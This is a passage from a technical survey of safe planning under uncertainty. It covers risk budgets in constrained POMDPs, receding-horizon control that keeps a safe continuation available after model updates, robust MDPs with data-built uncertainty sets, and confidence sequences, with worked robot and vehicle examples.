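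If the sensor reports rocks, the probability of rocks in A rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of driving through it rises to 8. An optimal policy for the usual constrained problem can still send the rover into A, because a report of no rocks would have lowered the expected cost to 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is 5. The budget rule also allows this, since the rover can assign a budget of 8 to the first report and 2 to the second. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

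Replanning does not fix the problem. In a simplified version where the limit allows exactly 5, a plan to go for A whatever the sensor reports earns 12. A rover that starts on that plan but replans after a report of rocks switches to B, and on average it earns less than the 10 it would have earned by choosing B at the outset. The 12 assumed that the rover would continue to A even after a report of rocks. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, describe the same mismatch between planned and actual choices in planners that enforce a constraint only at the start of each search. Their own planner removes unsafe actions from its tree of simulated futures as it searches, along with those actions' contribution to the estimated rewards.

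Ho and colleagues require the limit to hold at every point the rover can reach. The budget starts at the full limit and changes after each step by

next budget = (present budget − expected cost of this step) / γ

where γ is the discount factor. Every possible observation leads to the same next budget, so the rover can't borrow from good news to pay for bad. After a report of rocks it still has 5, and tunnel A at 8 is out of the question. The wheels can still suffer more than 5 in damage on a particular run, because a tunnel that is probably clear may turn out to be rocky.

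This stricter rule also excludes coin tosses that could lead to an unsafe choice. If the delivery robot's coin lands heads, the chosen action has an expected cost of 0.10, which exceeds the budget of 0.05, so the robot would have to take the detour every time. Ho and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under their rule never needs to randomise, and that Bellman's principle holds again once the budget is part of the state.

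They tested an algorithm called ARCS, which searches a tree of possible histories and records the remaining budget at each point. The results below compare ARCS with CGCP, an existing method for the usual constrained problem, which they ran both with a fixed plan and with replanning at every step. "Over budget" means the share of runs in which the remaining budget became negative. This share was zero for ARCS in all six tasks.

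| Task | CGCP, fixed plan: over budget | Reward | CGCP, replanned: over budget | Reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind a door | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| Rock sampling, small | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, large | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
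| Full tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

Only ARCS was designed to keep the budget from becoming negative. CGCP's average costs were mostly close to or below the limit, which is all the usual constraint requires. The table therefore mainly shows how often a policy with an acceptable average continues despite unfavorable new information. Replanning made this less frequent in five tasks but more frequent on the small rock-sampling map, where it also eliminated most of the reward.

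Tracking the budget takes a lot of computation because ARCS treats the same belief with two different budgets as two separate cases. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it had no effect, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only 14.9 on the medium map after 300 seconds. SARSOP, a planner without constraints, reached 23.9.

### What Bayesian updating preserves

The robot can learn about p in the same way as the rover learns about rocks. Suppose it considers p = 0.05 and p = 0.15 equally likely. The average is 0.10, so tossing a fair coin gives a risk of 0.05. If the robot then learns that p is 0.15, the same policy has a risk of 0.075. If it learns that p is 0.05, the risk is 0.025. The average of the two is still 0.05. This is true of any fixed policy and any kind of evidence, because

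P(fall) = Σ P(fall | evidence) × P(evidence)

where the sum covers everything the robot might learn. Updates don't change the risk on average, but a particular update can easily push the robot over its limit.

If the robot learns p before it has taken any risk, it can safely plan again with a fresh limit of 0.05. At p = 0.05 it takes the shortcut every time and earns 10. At p = 0.15 it takes the shortcut one time in three and earns 6 on average. The risk is 0.05 in both cases, and the average reward is 8, compared with 7 if the robot must choose without knowing p.

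Information that arrives after the robot has taken a risk is harder to handle. Suppose the robot tosses the coin on its first trip, gets through, and only then learns p. It has counted the trip as using its whole risk budget of 0.05. If p is 0.05, the trip's risk was only 0.025, and it seems reasonable to take the other 0.025 on a later trip. But if p is 0.15, the trip's risk was 0.075, and the robot can't undo that. If the robot takes the extra risk whenever p turns out to be 0.05, its total risk is 0.05 in that case and 0.075 in the other, an average of 0.0625, which is over the budget. It can take the extra risk only if its original plan allowed for it, for example by taking less risk on the first trip.

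The average also depends on the prior, the probabilities the robot assigned before it saw any evidence. If the prior includes only 0.05 and 0.15 as values of p, the average doesn't account for the possibility that p is really 0.20. It also doesn't account for someone waxing the floor if the prior gave that possibility no weight.

### Two controllers from 2026

Two recent papers combine Bayesian updates with receding-horizon control, in which the agent plans ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, give a bound for the whole series of plans. Their simulated robot arm has to push a box into a bookcase slot whose exact position it doesn't know. At each step the controller updates its belief about the slot and looks for a plan whose safety probability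 is at least β. If it finds one at each of T successive steps, the probability that all T predicted stretches are safe is at least

1 − T(1 − β)

The proof uses Boole's inequality, as in the example of the twenty trips. It can combine probabilities calculated from different beliefs because of the averaging property. If the risk is at most 1 − β whatever the controller has learned, it is also at most 1 − β on average.

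With β = 0.95, the bound reaches zero after 20 plans, which is one second of operation at 50 milliseconds per control step. A guarantee of 0.95 over 20 plans would need β = 0.9975, the same figure as for the robot with equal shares. Enwerem and colleagues note that the bound can be too pessimistic because it ignores the dependence between successive plans, which overlap.

The bound also assumes that every plan meets the constraint exactly, which the paper says its sample-based controller doesn't guarantee. The controller represents its belief with 16 samples, so at β = 0.95 it estimates the worst 5% of outcomes from a single sample. At that setting, the arm placed the box in 82% of 11 trials and never hit the bookcase, while at β = 0.50 it succeeded in 55% and made contact in 27%. Zero contacts in 11 trials is encouraging but compatible with a true contact rate of over 20%. The smallest safety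 margin reported at β = 0.95 was also negative.

Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) give a more limited guarantee in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems from Input-Output Data*. It covers the plan made in each cycle, but they state that it is not a joint guarantee for everything the controller does. Designers who want a joint guarantee over a fixed number of cycles can divide the allowed risk among those cycles.

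They tested the method on a simulated tomato farm, which had to reach a target yield on day 100 with a probability of at least 0.95. The planner sets temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide, and learns about the plants from noisy measurements of their mass. It checks each candidate plan against 5,000 simulated futures that it didn't use to design the plan. On day 75 it certified a plan in 155 of 200 runs, and all 155 plans reached the target. A planner that used its best estimates and ignored the remaining uncertainty missed the target in 119 of the 191 runs in which it found a plan.

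Lefringhausen and colleagues then let the controller replan every five days in those 155 runs. Again none missed the target, and the median cost fell from 24% above that of a planner with perfect knowledge to 14% above it.

The farm can fail only on harvest day, so the earlier cycles use up none of the risk budget, and the 5% risks of the five plans don't add up to 25%. If the last plan has a risk of at most 5% whatever the measurements have shown, the whole run does too, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong. The delivery robot can fall on every trip, so it has to track how much of its risk budget it has used.

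Both tests favored the models. The unknown quantities stayed fixed during each run, and Lefringhausen and colleagues drew the true plants from the same prior that their planner used. Enwerem and colleagues did not test cases where the planning model and the simulated world differ independently.

### When no plan fits the budget

An update can leave the agent without any acceptable plan. Suppose the robot learns that forklifts cross the detour, so the detour's risk is now 0.08, and the shortcut's risk is still 0.10. Both risks exceed the limit of 0.05, so neither route is allowed, and neither is any mixture of the two.

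The robot can take the least risky route anyway, which here is the detour at 0.08. Ho and colleagues use the action with the lowest expected cost when their search finds no feasible one. Similarly, if the farm controller can't certify a new plan in a later cycle, it follows the candidate with the lowest calculated bound until the next cycle. This happened in at most 2 of the 155 runs. This is sensible for a crop that will keep growing whatever the controller does, but the original limit no longer holds.

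Stopping is better if the agent can stop safely. The robot can stay in the waiting state with no risk of a fall and no reward. A drone in the air or a car on a motorway can't wait without risk, so the planner needs to model stopping as an action with its own risk and check in advance that stopping stays possible.

The third possibility is to relax the requirement. On day 75, the farm planner found no certifiable plan in 45 of the 200 runs, and in 8 of these even the planner with perfect knowledge found none. Lefringhausen and colleagues treat this as a warning to the operator, who can lower the target yield before the farm commits to a plan. A controller can also relax a limit without alerting the operator. The robot arm's controller always produces a command because it penalizes plans that break the safety constraint but can still choose them. The size of the penalty determines how much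 safety it trades for performance. If the designers want a person to decide whether to relax the limit, the controller has to report when its best plan exceeds it.

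## Receding-horizon control: keeping a safe continuation available

To keep an agent from running out of acceptable plans, control engineers have it accept a plan only if the plan ends in a state where the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Under a fixed model, this ensures that a safe plan exists every time the agent replans. A model update can break this guarantee, and researchers have proposed several ways to preserve it.

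### Plan, act and replan

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC), usually looks a fixed number of steps ahead and replans after every action. On a real machine, the parts of this loop run at different rates. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that updates its map about twice a second, its planned path ten times a second and its flight commands 200 times a second. The drone makes about five plans with each map. At 10 m/s, it flies about 5 m between maps, and the next one may show a wall across its path.

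An agent that plans only a short way ahead can reach a state where no action is safe. Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, can't steer around it, and has brakes that slow it by 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its braking deceleration, so it needs 10 m to stop. If the planner looks only 5 m ahead, every plan seems safe until the wall is 5 m away, which is 5 m too late to start braking.

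Designers avoid this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal safe set, a set of safe states that the agent can stay in forever by choosing suitable actions. The simplest example is standing still in front of the wall. Every plan for the vehicle must then end in a complete stop, although the vehicle usually replans long before it reaches that stop.

### Why the old plan stays valid

A controller has recursive feasibility if being able to solve its planning problem at the first step guarantees that it can do so at every later step. Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025) give this definition in *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* and note that a terminal safe set is the usual way to ensure the property. The proof, standard by about 2000, constructs a new plan by editing the old one. Suppose the old plan has actions a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1} and leads through safe states s₁, s₂, …,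 s_N, with s_N in the terminal safe set.

1. The agent executes a₀ and arrives at s₁, as the model predicted.
2. It drops a₀ from the plan. The remaining actions lead from s₁ through s₂, …, s_N, and the planner has already checked all of these states.
3. It appends an action that keeps it in the terminal safe set after s_N.

The edited plan again has N actions and meets every constraint, so the new planning problem has at least one solution. The planner can use a better plan if it finds one. The same argument applies after every later action.

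*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) applies this proof to systems with random disturbances. The controller simulates a noise-free copy of the system, gives it the same actions as the real one, and keeps it inside a safe region shrunk by a fixed distance. That distance is chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real system stays within it of the copy throughout the run. Because the copy has no noise, it always arrives where the model predicts, so the proof applies to it.

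This guarantee covers the whole run at once, so the risk doesn't add up over successive plans as it did in the twenty-trip example. By their formula, raising the safety probability from 95% to 99.99% increases the required distance only moderately, by at most about 75%.

The proof fails when the model changes between two solves. Under the new model, taking a₁ in s₁ may lead somewhere other than s₂, so the planner's earlier checks no longer cover the states the agent will pass through. At this step, the proof by Liu and colleagues equates the states predicted at one solve with the same states predicted at the next, which holds only if both solves use the same model. The appended action can also fail, because a set the agent can stay in under the old model may be impossible to stay in under the new one.

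### A vehicle, a wall and a revised estimate

Suppose the vehicle replans every 0.1 seconds, so it travels 1 m between plans. At 12 m from the wall, it plans to keep its speed for one more step and then brake, which should stop it 1 m from the wall. It executes the first step. At 11 m, new data lower the estimate of its braking from 5 to 4 m/s².

| Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Highest safe speed 11 m from the wall |
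|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.3 m | 11.5 m/s |
| 5 | 10.0 m | 10.5 m/s |
| 4.5 | 11.1 m | 9.9 m/s |
| 4 | 12.5 m | 9.4 m/s |
| 3.5 | 14.3 m | 8.8 m/s |

The vehicle now needs 12.5 m to stop but is only 11 m from the wall, so no safe plan remains. Even at full braking, it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. If the brakes were this weak all along, the vehicle had to start braking at least 12.5 m from the wall, but the software still reported a valid plan when it passed that point.

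The vehicle could instead plan for every braking value from 4 to 6 m/s². It would then always leave 12.5 m to stop at this speed. If new data narrow the range to between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², the longest possible stopping distance falls to 11.1 m, and the existing plan still works. It would still work after any other narrowing, because a plan that is safe for every value in a range is safe for every value in part of that range. The drawback is that the vehicle must travel more slowly. At 11 m from the wall, it can travel at up to 9.4 m/s, compared with 10.5 m/s if it planned only for the single estimate of 5 m/s².

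A revision to between 3.5 and 4.5, by contrast, would add values outside the old range, and at 3.5 the vehicle needs 14.3 m. The method therefore requires an initial range that includes the true value and updates that only remove values.

### Model sets that only shrink

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, build both requirements into a controller that learns its model as it operates. After each batch of data, a statistical method gives a best estimate μ of the next state for every state and action, together with an error margin. The controller keeps the models that lie within the margins of the latest update and of all earlier ones:

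F_n = { f : |f(z) − μ_k(z)| ≤ margin_k(z) for every state-action pair z and every update k ≤ n }

Updates can remove models from F_n but never add them. The controller executes only plans that satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal safe set under every model in F_n.

The terminal safe set also changes, and Prajapat and colleagues make three assumptions about it. An update can add states to it but can't remove any. A known policy keeps the agent inside it, with some margin, under every remaining model and every possible disturbance. The agent can also move between any two states in the set within a fixed number of steps. Together with the shrinking set of models, these assumptions make the proof work again. The old plan still avoids unsafe states because the planner has already checked it against all the remaining models, and it still ends in the terminal safe set because that set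 has lost no states.

The controller has to learn as well as stay safe, but it can't aim precisely for an informative state while it is unsure how the system moves. It therefore looks for a safe plan that would reach an informative state under at least one model in F_n. If the real system follows that model closely, the controller collects the intended data. If the system ends up somewhere else, the controller learns that the model was wrong.

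The controller decides when to stop exploring by comparing the best reward that any remaining model allows with a reward that its best safe plan is sure to reach under every remaining model. Once the gap is small enough, more learning can't improve the plan by much, so the controller stops exploring even if other parts of the environment remain largely unknown.

The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system satisfies its constraints at all times, exploration ends after a limited number of updates, and the final policy earns within Kε of the best comparable policy. The designers choose the tolerance ε, and K is a constant greater than 10, so the reward bound is informative only if ε is quite small. The comparison excludes safe policies that the agent could discover only by trying unsafe ones. The failure probability δ covers only the event that the true dynamics lie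 outside F_n at some update, so replanning more often doesn't increase it.

The theorem also requires that the disturbances are bounded, that the dynamics are smooth with a known limit on how complicated they are, and that the controller's model of the dynamics is already accurate to within a small tolerance inside the terminal safe set. If the system magnifies errors from step to step, the amount of exploration in the bound can grow exponentially with the planning horizon, even when the disturbances are small.

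Prajapat and colleagues tested the controller in simulations of a drone tracing a heart-shaped path and a racing car following a track. They measured its distance from an ideal controller that knew the dynamics exactly. Over ten random seeds, its accumulated error was about a tenth that of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored for 500 steps with the drone or 1,000 with the car before starting the task. Calculating a sequence of commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, which is fast enough for many vehicles.

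The shrinking set is reliable only if the true value stays constant. Suppose driving on a dry road has narrowed the range for the vehicle's braking deceleration to between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s². Rain then reduces the true value to 4. The set can't widen to include it, so the designers have to discard the old data and start again from a range such as 4 to 6. Learning had allowed the vehicle to drive closer to the wall, which also made it more vulnerable to a change in the weather. At 10 m/s on the dry road, it needed to allow only 10.4 m for braking. If it is moving at that speed between 10.4 and 12.5 m from the wall when the range resets, it has no plan that is safe for the new range.

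### Accepting an update only if a safe plan remains

Another approach is to test each update before the controller uses it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (Zanon and Gros, 2019) combines a receding-horizon controller with a learning algorithm that adjusts the controller's parameters to reduce its costs. The controller predicts with a linear model and a set W of possible prediction errors. It tightens its constraints so that no sequence of errors from W can cause a violation. Zanon and Gros point out that the usual proof of recursive feasibility holds only while the parameters stay fixed, since changing them can change W and leave the controller with no solution.

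They suggest three ways to handle this:

- The controller can accept a change only if its planning problem still has a solution.
- It can reduce the size of the change until a solution exists.
- The learning algorithm can include feasibility among its own constraints, so that it never proposes an infeasible change.

In each case, the controller has a plan that is safe under the new parameters when it adopts them. The usual proof then applies from that moment until the parameters change again.

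Rejecting or shrinking a change that leaves no safe plan works well when the change is optional, such as a new setting that would save fuel. It can be dangerous when the change reflects new evidence about the world. Suppose the vehicle is 11 m from the wall and the learning algorithm proposes lowering the braking estimate from 5 to 4 m/s². Stopping would then require 12.5 m, so the controller rejects the change. If the controller tries half the change, the estimate becomes 4.5 m/s² and stopping still requires 11.1 m. If it tries a quarter, the estimate becomes 4.75 m/s², stopping requires 10.5 m, and the controller accepts. But the brakes still deliver only 4 m/s², so the vehicle hits the wall even though the software reports a safe plan.

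Zanon and Gros avoid this by giving the data priority. The learning algorithm can choose only sets W that contain every prediction error observed so far. If a new error falls outside W, the controller enlarges W immediately, even if this leaves the planner without a solution. In that case, the controller relaxes its safety constraints and heavily penalizes each violation in its plan. Zanon and Gros acknowledge that safety may be lost during this time and expect the controller to recover quickly. That may be reasonable for a chemical tank that is briefly too warm, but not for a vehicle that could hit a wall before the controller recovers.

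Under their safety theorem, the chance of ever violating a constraint is at most the chance that W fails to cover some error the real system can produce. They also argue that no finite amount of data can reduce this chance to zero without further assumptions about the system, since the next observation may always be more extreme than any before it. In their two simulated examples, no parameter change left the planner without a solution, so the simulations don't show how well the remedies work.

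Exploring by adding random noise to a safe action can make the action unsafe. Zanon and Gros instead add the randomness to the planner's objective. This biases the planner's choice in a random direction, but the chosen action must still satisfy every safety constraint.

### Keeping the last safe plan as a backup

A planner can also fail to find a safe plan when one exists, for example because the solver runs out of time. A simple remedy, based on the proof of recursive feasibility, is for the controller to store the rest of its last safe plan and execute the next stored action whenever it can't find a new plan. When the stored actions run out, the agent is in the terminal safe set and can stay there.

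A predictive safety filter uses the same idea to supervise an agent that chooses its actions by another method, such as a neural network. Before the agent executes an action, the filter looks for a plan that starts with that action and ends in the terminal safe set. If it finds one, it allows the action and stores the rest of the plan. Otherwise it substitutes either a similar action for which it can find such a plan or the next action from the stored plan. Prajapat and colleagues note that such filters can keep an agent safe while it learns, but usually lose any guarantee that it will learn the best policy.

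For complicated machines, finding the terminal safe set is often the hardest part. Fontanari and colleagues approximate this set for a robot arm by using a neural network to estimate how fast the joints can move while the arm can still stop within its limits, then subtracting a safety margin. The arm may be unable to stay inside this approximate set, so requiring each plan to end there no longer ensures that a next plan will exist.

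Their controller therefore tries to solve up to 35 planning problems in parallel, each requiring the arm to be in the set at a different future step. It uses the solution that reaches the set latest. If it solves none of them, it follows its previous plan, which still leads to a state in the set. If the arm gets close to that state before the controller finds a new plan, one processor keeps following the old plan while another calculates how to bring the arm to a stop from that state.

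In 500 simulated runs of a three-joint arm, this controller completed up to 21% more tasks and failed up to 6% fewer than an earlier version that solved one problem at a time. Much of the benefit remained with only four processor cores. The guarantees assume an exact model, because the stored plan has to lead to the state the controller predicted.

Asadi and Sharma (2026), in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, use a backup plan in a controller that deliberately changes its model during operation. Planning with a detailed model can be slow, so the controller predicts with a simplified model that has fewer variables. It calculates how far the simplified predictions could differ from those of the full model and tightens its safety constraints by that amount. If it can't find a safe plan, it tries again with more variables. It also recalculates every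 plan the solver returns before accepting it. If no version of the model gives an acceptable plan, the controller follows the stored backup plan.

The system provably stays safe however often the controller switches between simplified models. The stored plan remains valid after a switch because the controller has certified it against the full model, which never changes. The terminal safe set is also fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the simplified model.

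In a simulation with 160 variables, one variable was enough for good performance under ordinary conditions, but a controller limited to that variable crossed the safety limit repeatedly. The certified controller stayed safe, using up to 32 variables near the limit and fewer further away. Adding variables sometimes made the error bound larger before it became smaller, which is a good reason to check each version separately. The proof does not cover disturbances or differences between the full model and the real system.

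A stored plan therefore protects against a failed calculation much better than against a wrong model. At 11 m from the wall, the vehicle's stored plan is to brake as hard as possible, but under the revised estimate that plan ends in a collision. A controller that receives a model update should first recheck its stored plan under the new model. This is much faster than searching for a new plan, and it shows whether the agent still has a safe one. The vehicle should brake hard in either case, but if the check fails, it can also warn people near the wall.

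None of these tests used a physical machine. Fontanari and colleagues allowed for computing time by limiting each round of planning to 4 milliseconds in a 5-millisecond control cycle, but a simulated arm still moves exactly as its equations predict. The backup plans assume that a real machine will do the same, and a hardware test would challenge that assumption more than any other.

### Calculating the safe choices in advance

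Siriya, Chen and Pu (2024), in *Towards Fast and Safety-Guaranteed Trajectory Planning and Tracking for Time-Varying Systems*, consider an underwater vehicle whose motion changes predictably with the waves. Before the run, they calculate a controller that makes the vehicle follow a simpler virtual one, and a bound on how far apart the two can get under the worst disturbances. During the run, the planner only has to steer the virtual vehicle and keep it at least that far from obstacles. It can replan when the sensors find a new obstacle, without repeating the slow calculation.

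The method can handle changing dynamics because the calculation already includes how they will change over time. In simulation, the vehicle reached its goal through obstacles that it discovered on the way. If the waves differ from the forecast by more than the assumed disturbances, the distance bound may be wrong. A learned model update is different because the calculation did not include the new dynamics in advance.

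*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also does the safety calculation in advance, but leaves the controller more freedom. The controller should reach a goal without entering unsafe states, with at least a given probability, while keeping a quantity such as energy use low. In the paper's running example, a car with noisy steering has to reach a target area and avoid obstacles with a probability of at least 0.9, using as little control effort as possible.

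The calculation before the run uses an interval MDP, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. Riccardi and colleagues divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells, and group similar steering and speed commands into single actions. They look for a policy that reaches the target with at least the required probability even in the worst case. Because each action stands for a group of commands, this policy gives the car a set of permitted commands in every cell.

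During the run, a receding-horizon controller chooses the permitted command that uses the least energy. To do this quickly, it uses an approximate model of the car, and this approximation sometimes leaves its optimisation problem without a solution. The car can then use any permitted command, which may waste energy, but the probability bound still holds because the calculation before the run covered every way of choosing among the permitted commands. An ordinary receding-horizon controller relies on a single search to find a plan that is both efficient and safe, so a failed search can leave the agent without an efficient or a safe plan.

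Junges and colleagues used permitted sets in a similar way to let a robot learn the costs of its actions. Riccardi and colleagues extend the idea to systems with continuous motion and uncertain transition probabilities. On existing test problems, their method achieved lower costs than methods that fix a single command in each cell, but its guaranteed probability was slightly lower. A lower guarantee is to be expected because the probability bounds have to hold for every command in a group, and larger groups need wider bounds.

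The probability bounds also keep a permitted set valid after some model updates. If the designers calculated the delivery robot's set for any fall probability p between 0.02 and 0.04, the robot can revise p to 0.03 without recalculating the set. A revision to 0.06 invalidates the set, and the robot should use only the detour until it has a new set. Riccardi and colleagues assume that the disturbances follow the same distribution throughout the run, so their guarantee does not cover a change like this.

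## Planning against a set of models: robust methods from the 2000s

A plan that is safe for every fall probability between 0.02 and 0.04 protects the robot only if the true value lies in that range. Robust planning therefore needs a way to plan for the worst model in a set and a way to build a set that very probably contains the true model. An agent with both can update its model any number of times and keep its safety guarantee, as long as the world doesn't change.

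In 2000, Givan, Leach and Dean studied MDPs with intervals in place of exact probabilities. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) dealt with uncertainty sets more generally. Work on robust planning, such as the 2026 tree search paper *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, still cites both 2005 papers.

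### The worst-case recursion

Let U(s,a) be the uncertainty set for action a in state s, which contains every row of next-state probabilities that the planner considers possible. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of staying safe for the next k steps that the agent can guarantee from state s. It is 0 in every unsafe state, and V₀ is 1 in every safe state. For a safe state with k steps left,

V_k(s) = max_a min_{P ∈ U(s,a)} Σ P(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

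After the agent picks an action, an imaginary opponent picks the row of transition probabilities that is worst for the agent. If every true row lies in its set, the resulting safety probability is a lower bound on the real one. The same calculation works for reward if the planner adds r(s,a) at each step.

Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, use a recursion of this kind for systems with continuous motion. They replace the system with a simpler model and treat the difference between the two as uncertainty. They note that errors in the transition probabilities generally reduce safety more as the horizon grows, but their recursion still converges to a lower bound for tasks with no fixed end.

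The recursion above finds the safest policy, which for the robot means always taking the detour. Finding the policy with the highest reward among those that meet a safety threshold is harder, because the linear programme from the 1960s needs one fixed model for its flow condition, and the worst model in a set depends on the policy. The risk budget still works if the planner applies the budget rule to every row in the set, because the total risk then stays within the original budget whichever model is true.

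These methods assume rectangularity, which means the opponent can choose the row for each state and action independently of the others. Without this assumption, the planner couldn't minimise one row at a time. But it can make a route look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the robot climbs one ramp and descends another with a load that may sit too far forward or too far back. A forward load gives a risk of 0.04 on the way up and 0.01 on the way down, and a load at the back gives the reverse. The total risk is just under 0.05 in both cases. A rectangular set also allows a risk of 0.04 on both ramps, which can't happen, so the worst-case risk rises to 0.078. The planner would then reject a route that meets the threshold. The assumption never makes it accept an unsafe route, because the larger set still contains both real possibilities.

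### Finding the worst row

Suppose a robot takes an action with three possible outcomes. It arrives with an estimated probability of 0.80, gets delayed with probability 0.10 and falls with probability 0.10. It stays safe for the rest of the run with probability 1 if it arrives, 0.9 if it gets delayed and 0 if it falls, so the estimated safety probability is 0.80 + 0.09 = 0.89.

An L1-ball uncertainty set contains every row within a certain L1 distance of the estimate. With a radius of 0.10, the opponent can move at most 0.05 of probability, because each move changes two entries by the same amount. It moves this 0.05 from the safest outcome to the riskiest, which raises the chance of a fall to 0.15, lowers the chance of arriving to 0.75, and brings the safety probability to 0.84. If the safest outcome had a probability below 0.05, the opponent would take the rest from the next safest.

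*Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find the worst row for an interval MDP. The planner starts every outcome at its lower bound, then raises the outcomes toward their upper bounds, riskiest first, until the probabilities sum to 1. With bounds 0.05 either side of the estimates above, this produces the same worst row as the L1 ball. Both methods only need to sort the outcomes by how safe they are, so a worst-case step takes little more computation than an ordinary one.

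### Building the set from data

The size of the ball can come from counting outcomes. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true row is twice the largest error for any group of outcomes, such as "delayed or fallen". With k outcomes there are 2^k − 2 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that n independent samples underestimate a particular group by at least ε/2 is at most exp(−nε²/2). Adding up these chances over all groups and over R rows, setting the total equal to an error probability δ and solving for ε gives

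radius = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every true row then lies within its radius of the estimate. Each row can have its own n, so a route the robot has taken often gets a smaller margin than one it has hardly tried. Some shields and some recent certificates for software agents start from similarly built sets.

The robot's shortcut has two outcomes, so k = 2, and only one row is uncertain, so R = 1. If the estimate of p is 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the robot can use the shortcut as follows.

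| Shortcut trips in the data | Radius | Upper bound on p | Probability of taking the shortcut | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.236 | 0.21 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.143 | 0.35 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.44 | 6.6 |
| p known exactly | 0 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 7.0 |

The error probability δ measures confidence in the upper bound, not the chance of a fall, even though it happens to equal the risk limit here.

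Adding uncertain rows widens the set only slightly. With 1,000 uncertain rows and 1,000 samples of each, the bound on p rises from 0.143 to 0.173. Adding outcomes widens the set more, because the formula contains 2 raised to the number of outcomes. With 1,000 samples, a single row with 50 outcomes lets the opponent move 0.137 of probability, compared with 0.043 for the shortcut.

Collecting the data is itself a safety problem, because at p = 0.10 the 1,000 test trips would include about 100 falls. The designers would therefore want a simulator or a well-padded robot. The list of outcomes also has to be complete, because the formula gives no probability to a hazard missing from the list.

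### Which updates keep the guarantee

A policy that is safe for every model in a set stays safe when an update only removes models, provided the true model remains. The robot can then keep using that policy or look for one with higher reward.

An updated set can also extend beyond the old one. After 1,000 trips with 100 falls, the robot's interval for p runs from 0.057 to 0.143. If the next 1,000 trips include 130 falls, the estimate rises to 0.115 and the new interval runs from 0.085 to 0.145. The old policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.35, so its worst-case risk is now about 0.051, just over the limit.

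But if the first interval was right, the old policy is still safe. If p lies in both intervals, it lies in their overlap, so the planner can keep 0.143 as the upper bound and use 0.085 as the lower bound. If the planner keeps only the overlap of all the sets so far, no update can enlarge the set. The controller of Prajapat and colleagues keeps the overlap of its model sets in this way. If the overlap is empty, at least one interval was wrong or the floor has changed.

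### Why repeated intervals lose their confidence

The overlap is reliable only if all the intervals contain p at once, and ordinary confidence intervals don't guarantee that. A 95% interval contains p at least 95% of the time when the number of trips is fixed in advance. If the robot computed 20 such intervals, each from its own batch of trips, the chance that at least one missed p could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

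Intervals based on all the data so far share much of their evidence, so their errors still build up, but more slowly. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this in 10,000 simulated runs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some values of p, an endless series of the usual kinds of interval, including Hoeffding's, is certain to miss p at some point, even if each interval has a very small error probability.

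A planner that collects data until the shortcut looks acceptable makes this worse, because it tends to stop when chance has made the shortcut look safer than it is. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right.

The robot needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that are all right together with the stated probability. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference in the position of "for every n". For ordinary intervals C_n,

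for every n: P(p ∈ C_n) ≥ 1 − δ

For a confidence sequence,

P(p ∈ C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

One way to get a guarantee that covers every update is to split the error probability δ among the updates. The i-th update can use 6δ/(π²i²), because these amounts never add up to more than δ, however many updates there are. If the robot updates after every 1,000 trips and its estimate stays at 0.10, its upper bound is 0.146 after the first update and 0.121 after the tenth, compared with 0.114 for the ordinary interval after the same number of trips. The robot's expected reward after 10,000 trips is therefore only slightly lower, about 6.5 instead of 6.6.

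A split that halves the error probability at each update also keeps the total within δ, but Kueffner and colleagues show that the intervals never shrink to zero if the updates are evenly spaced. For the robot, the upper bound would stay above 0.118 even after a million trips.

Another way is to treat the data as one continuous stream. For outcomes recorded as 0 or 1, a formula by Howard and colleagues gives the interval

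estimate ± 0.85 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/n)

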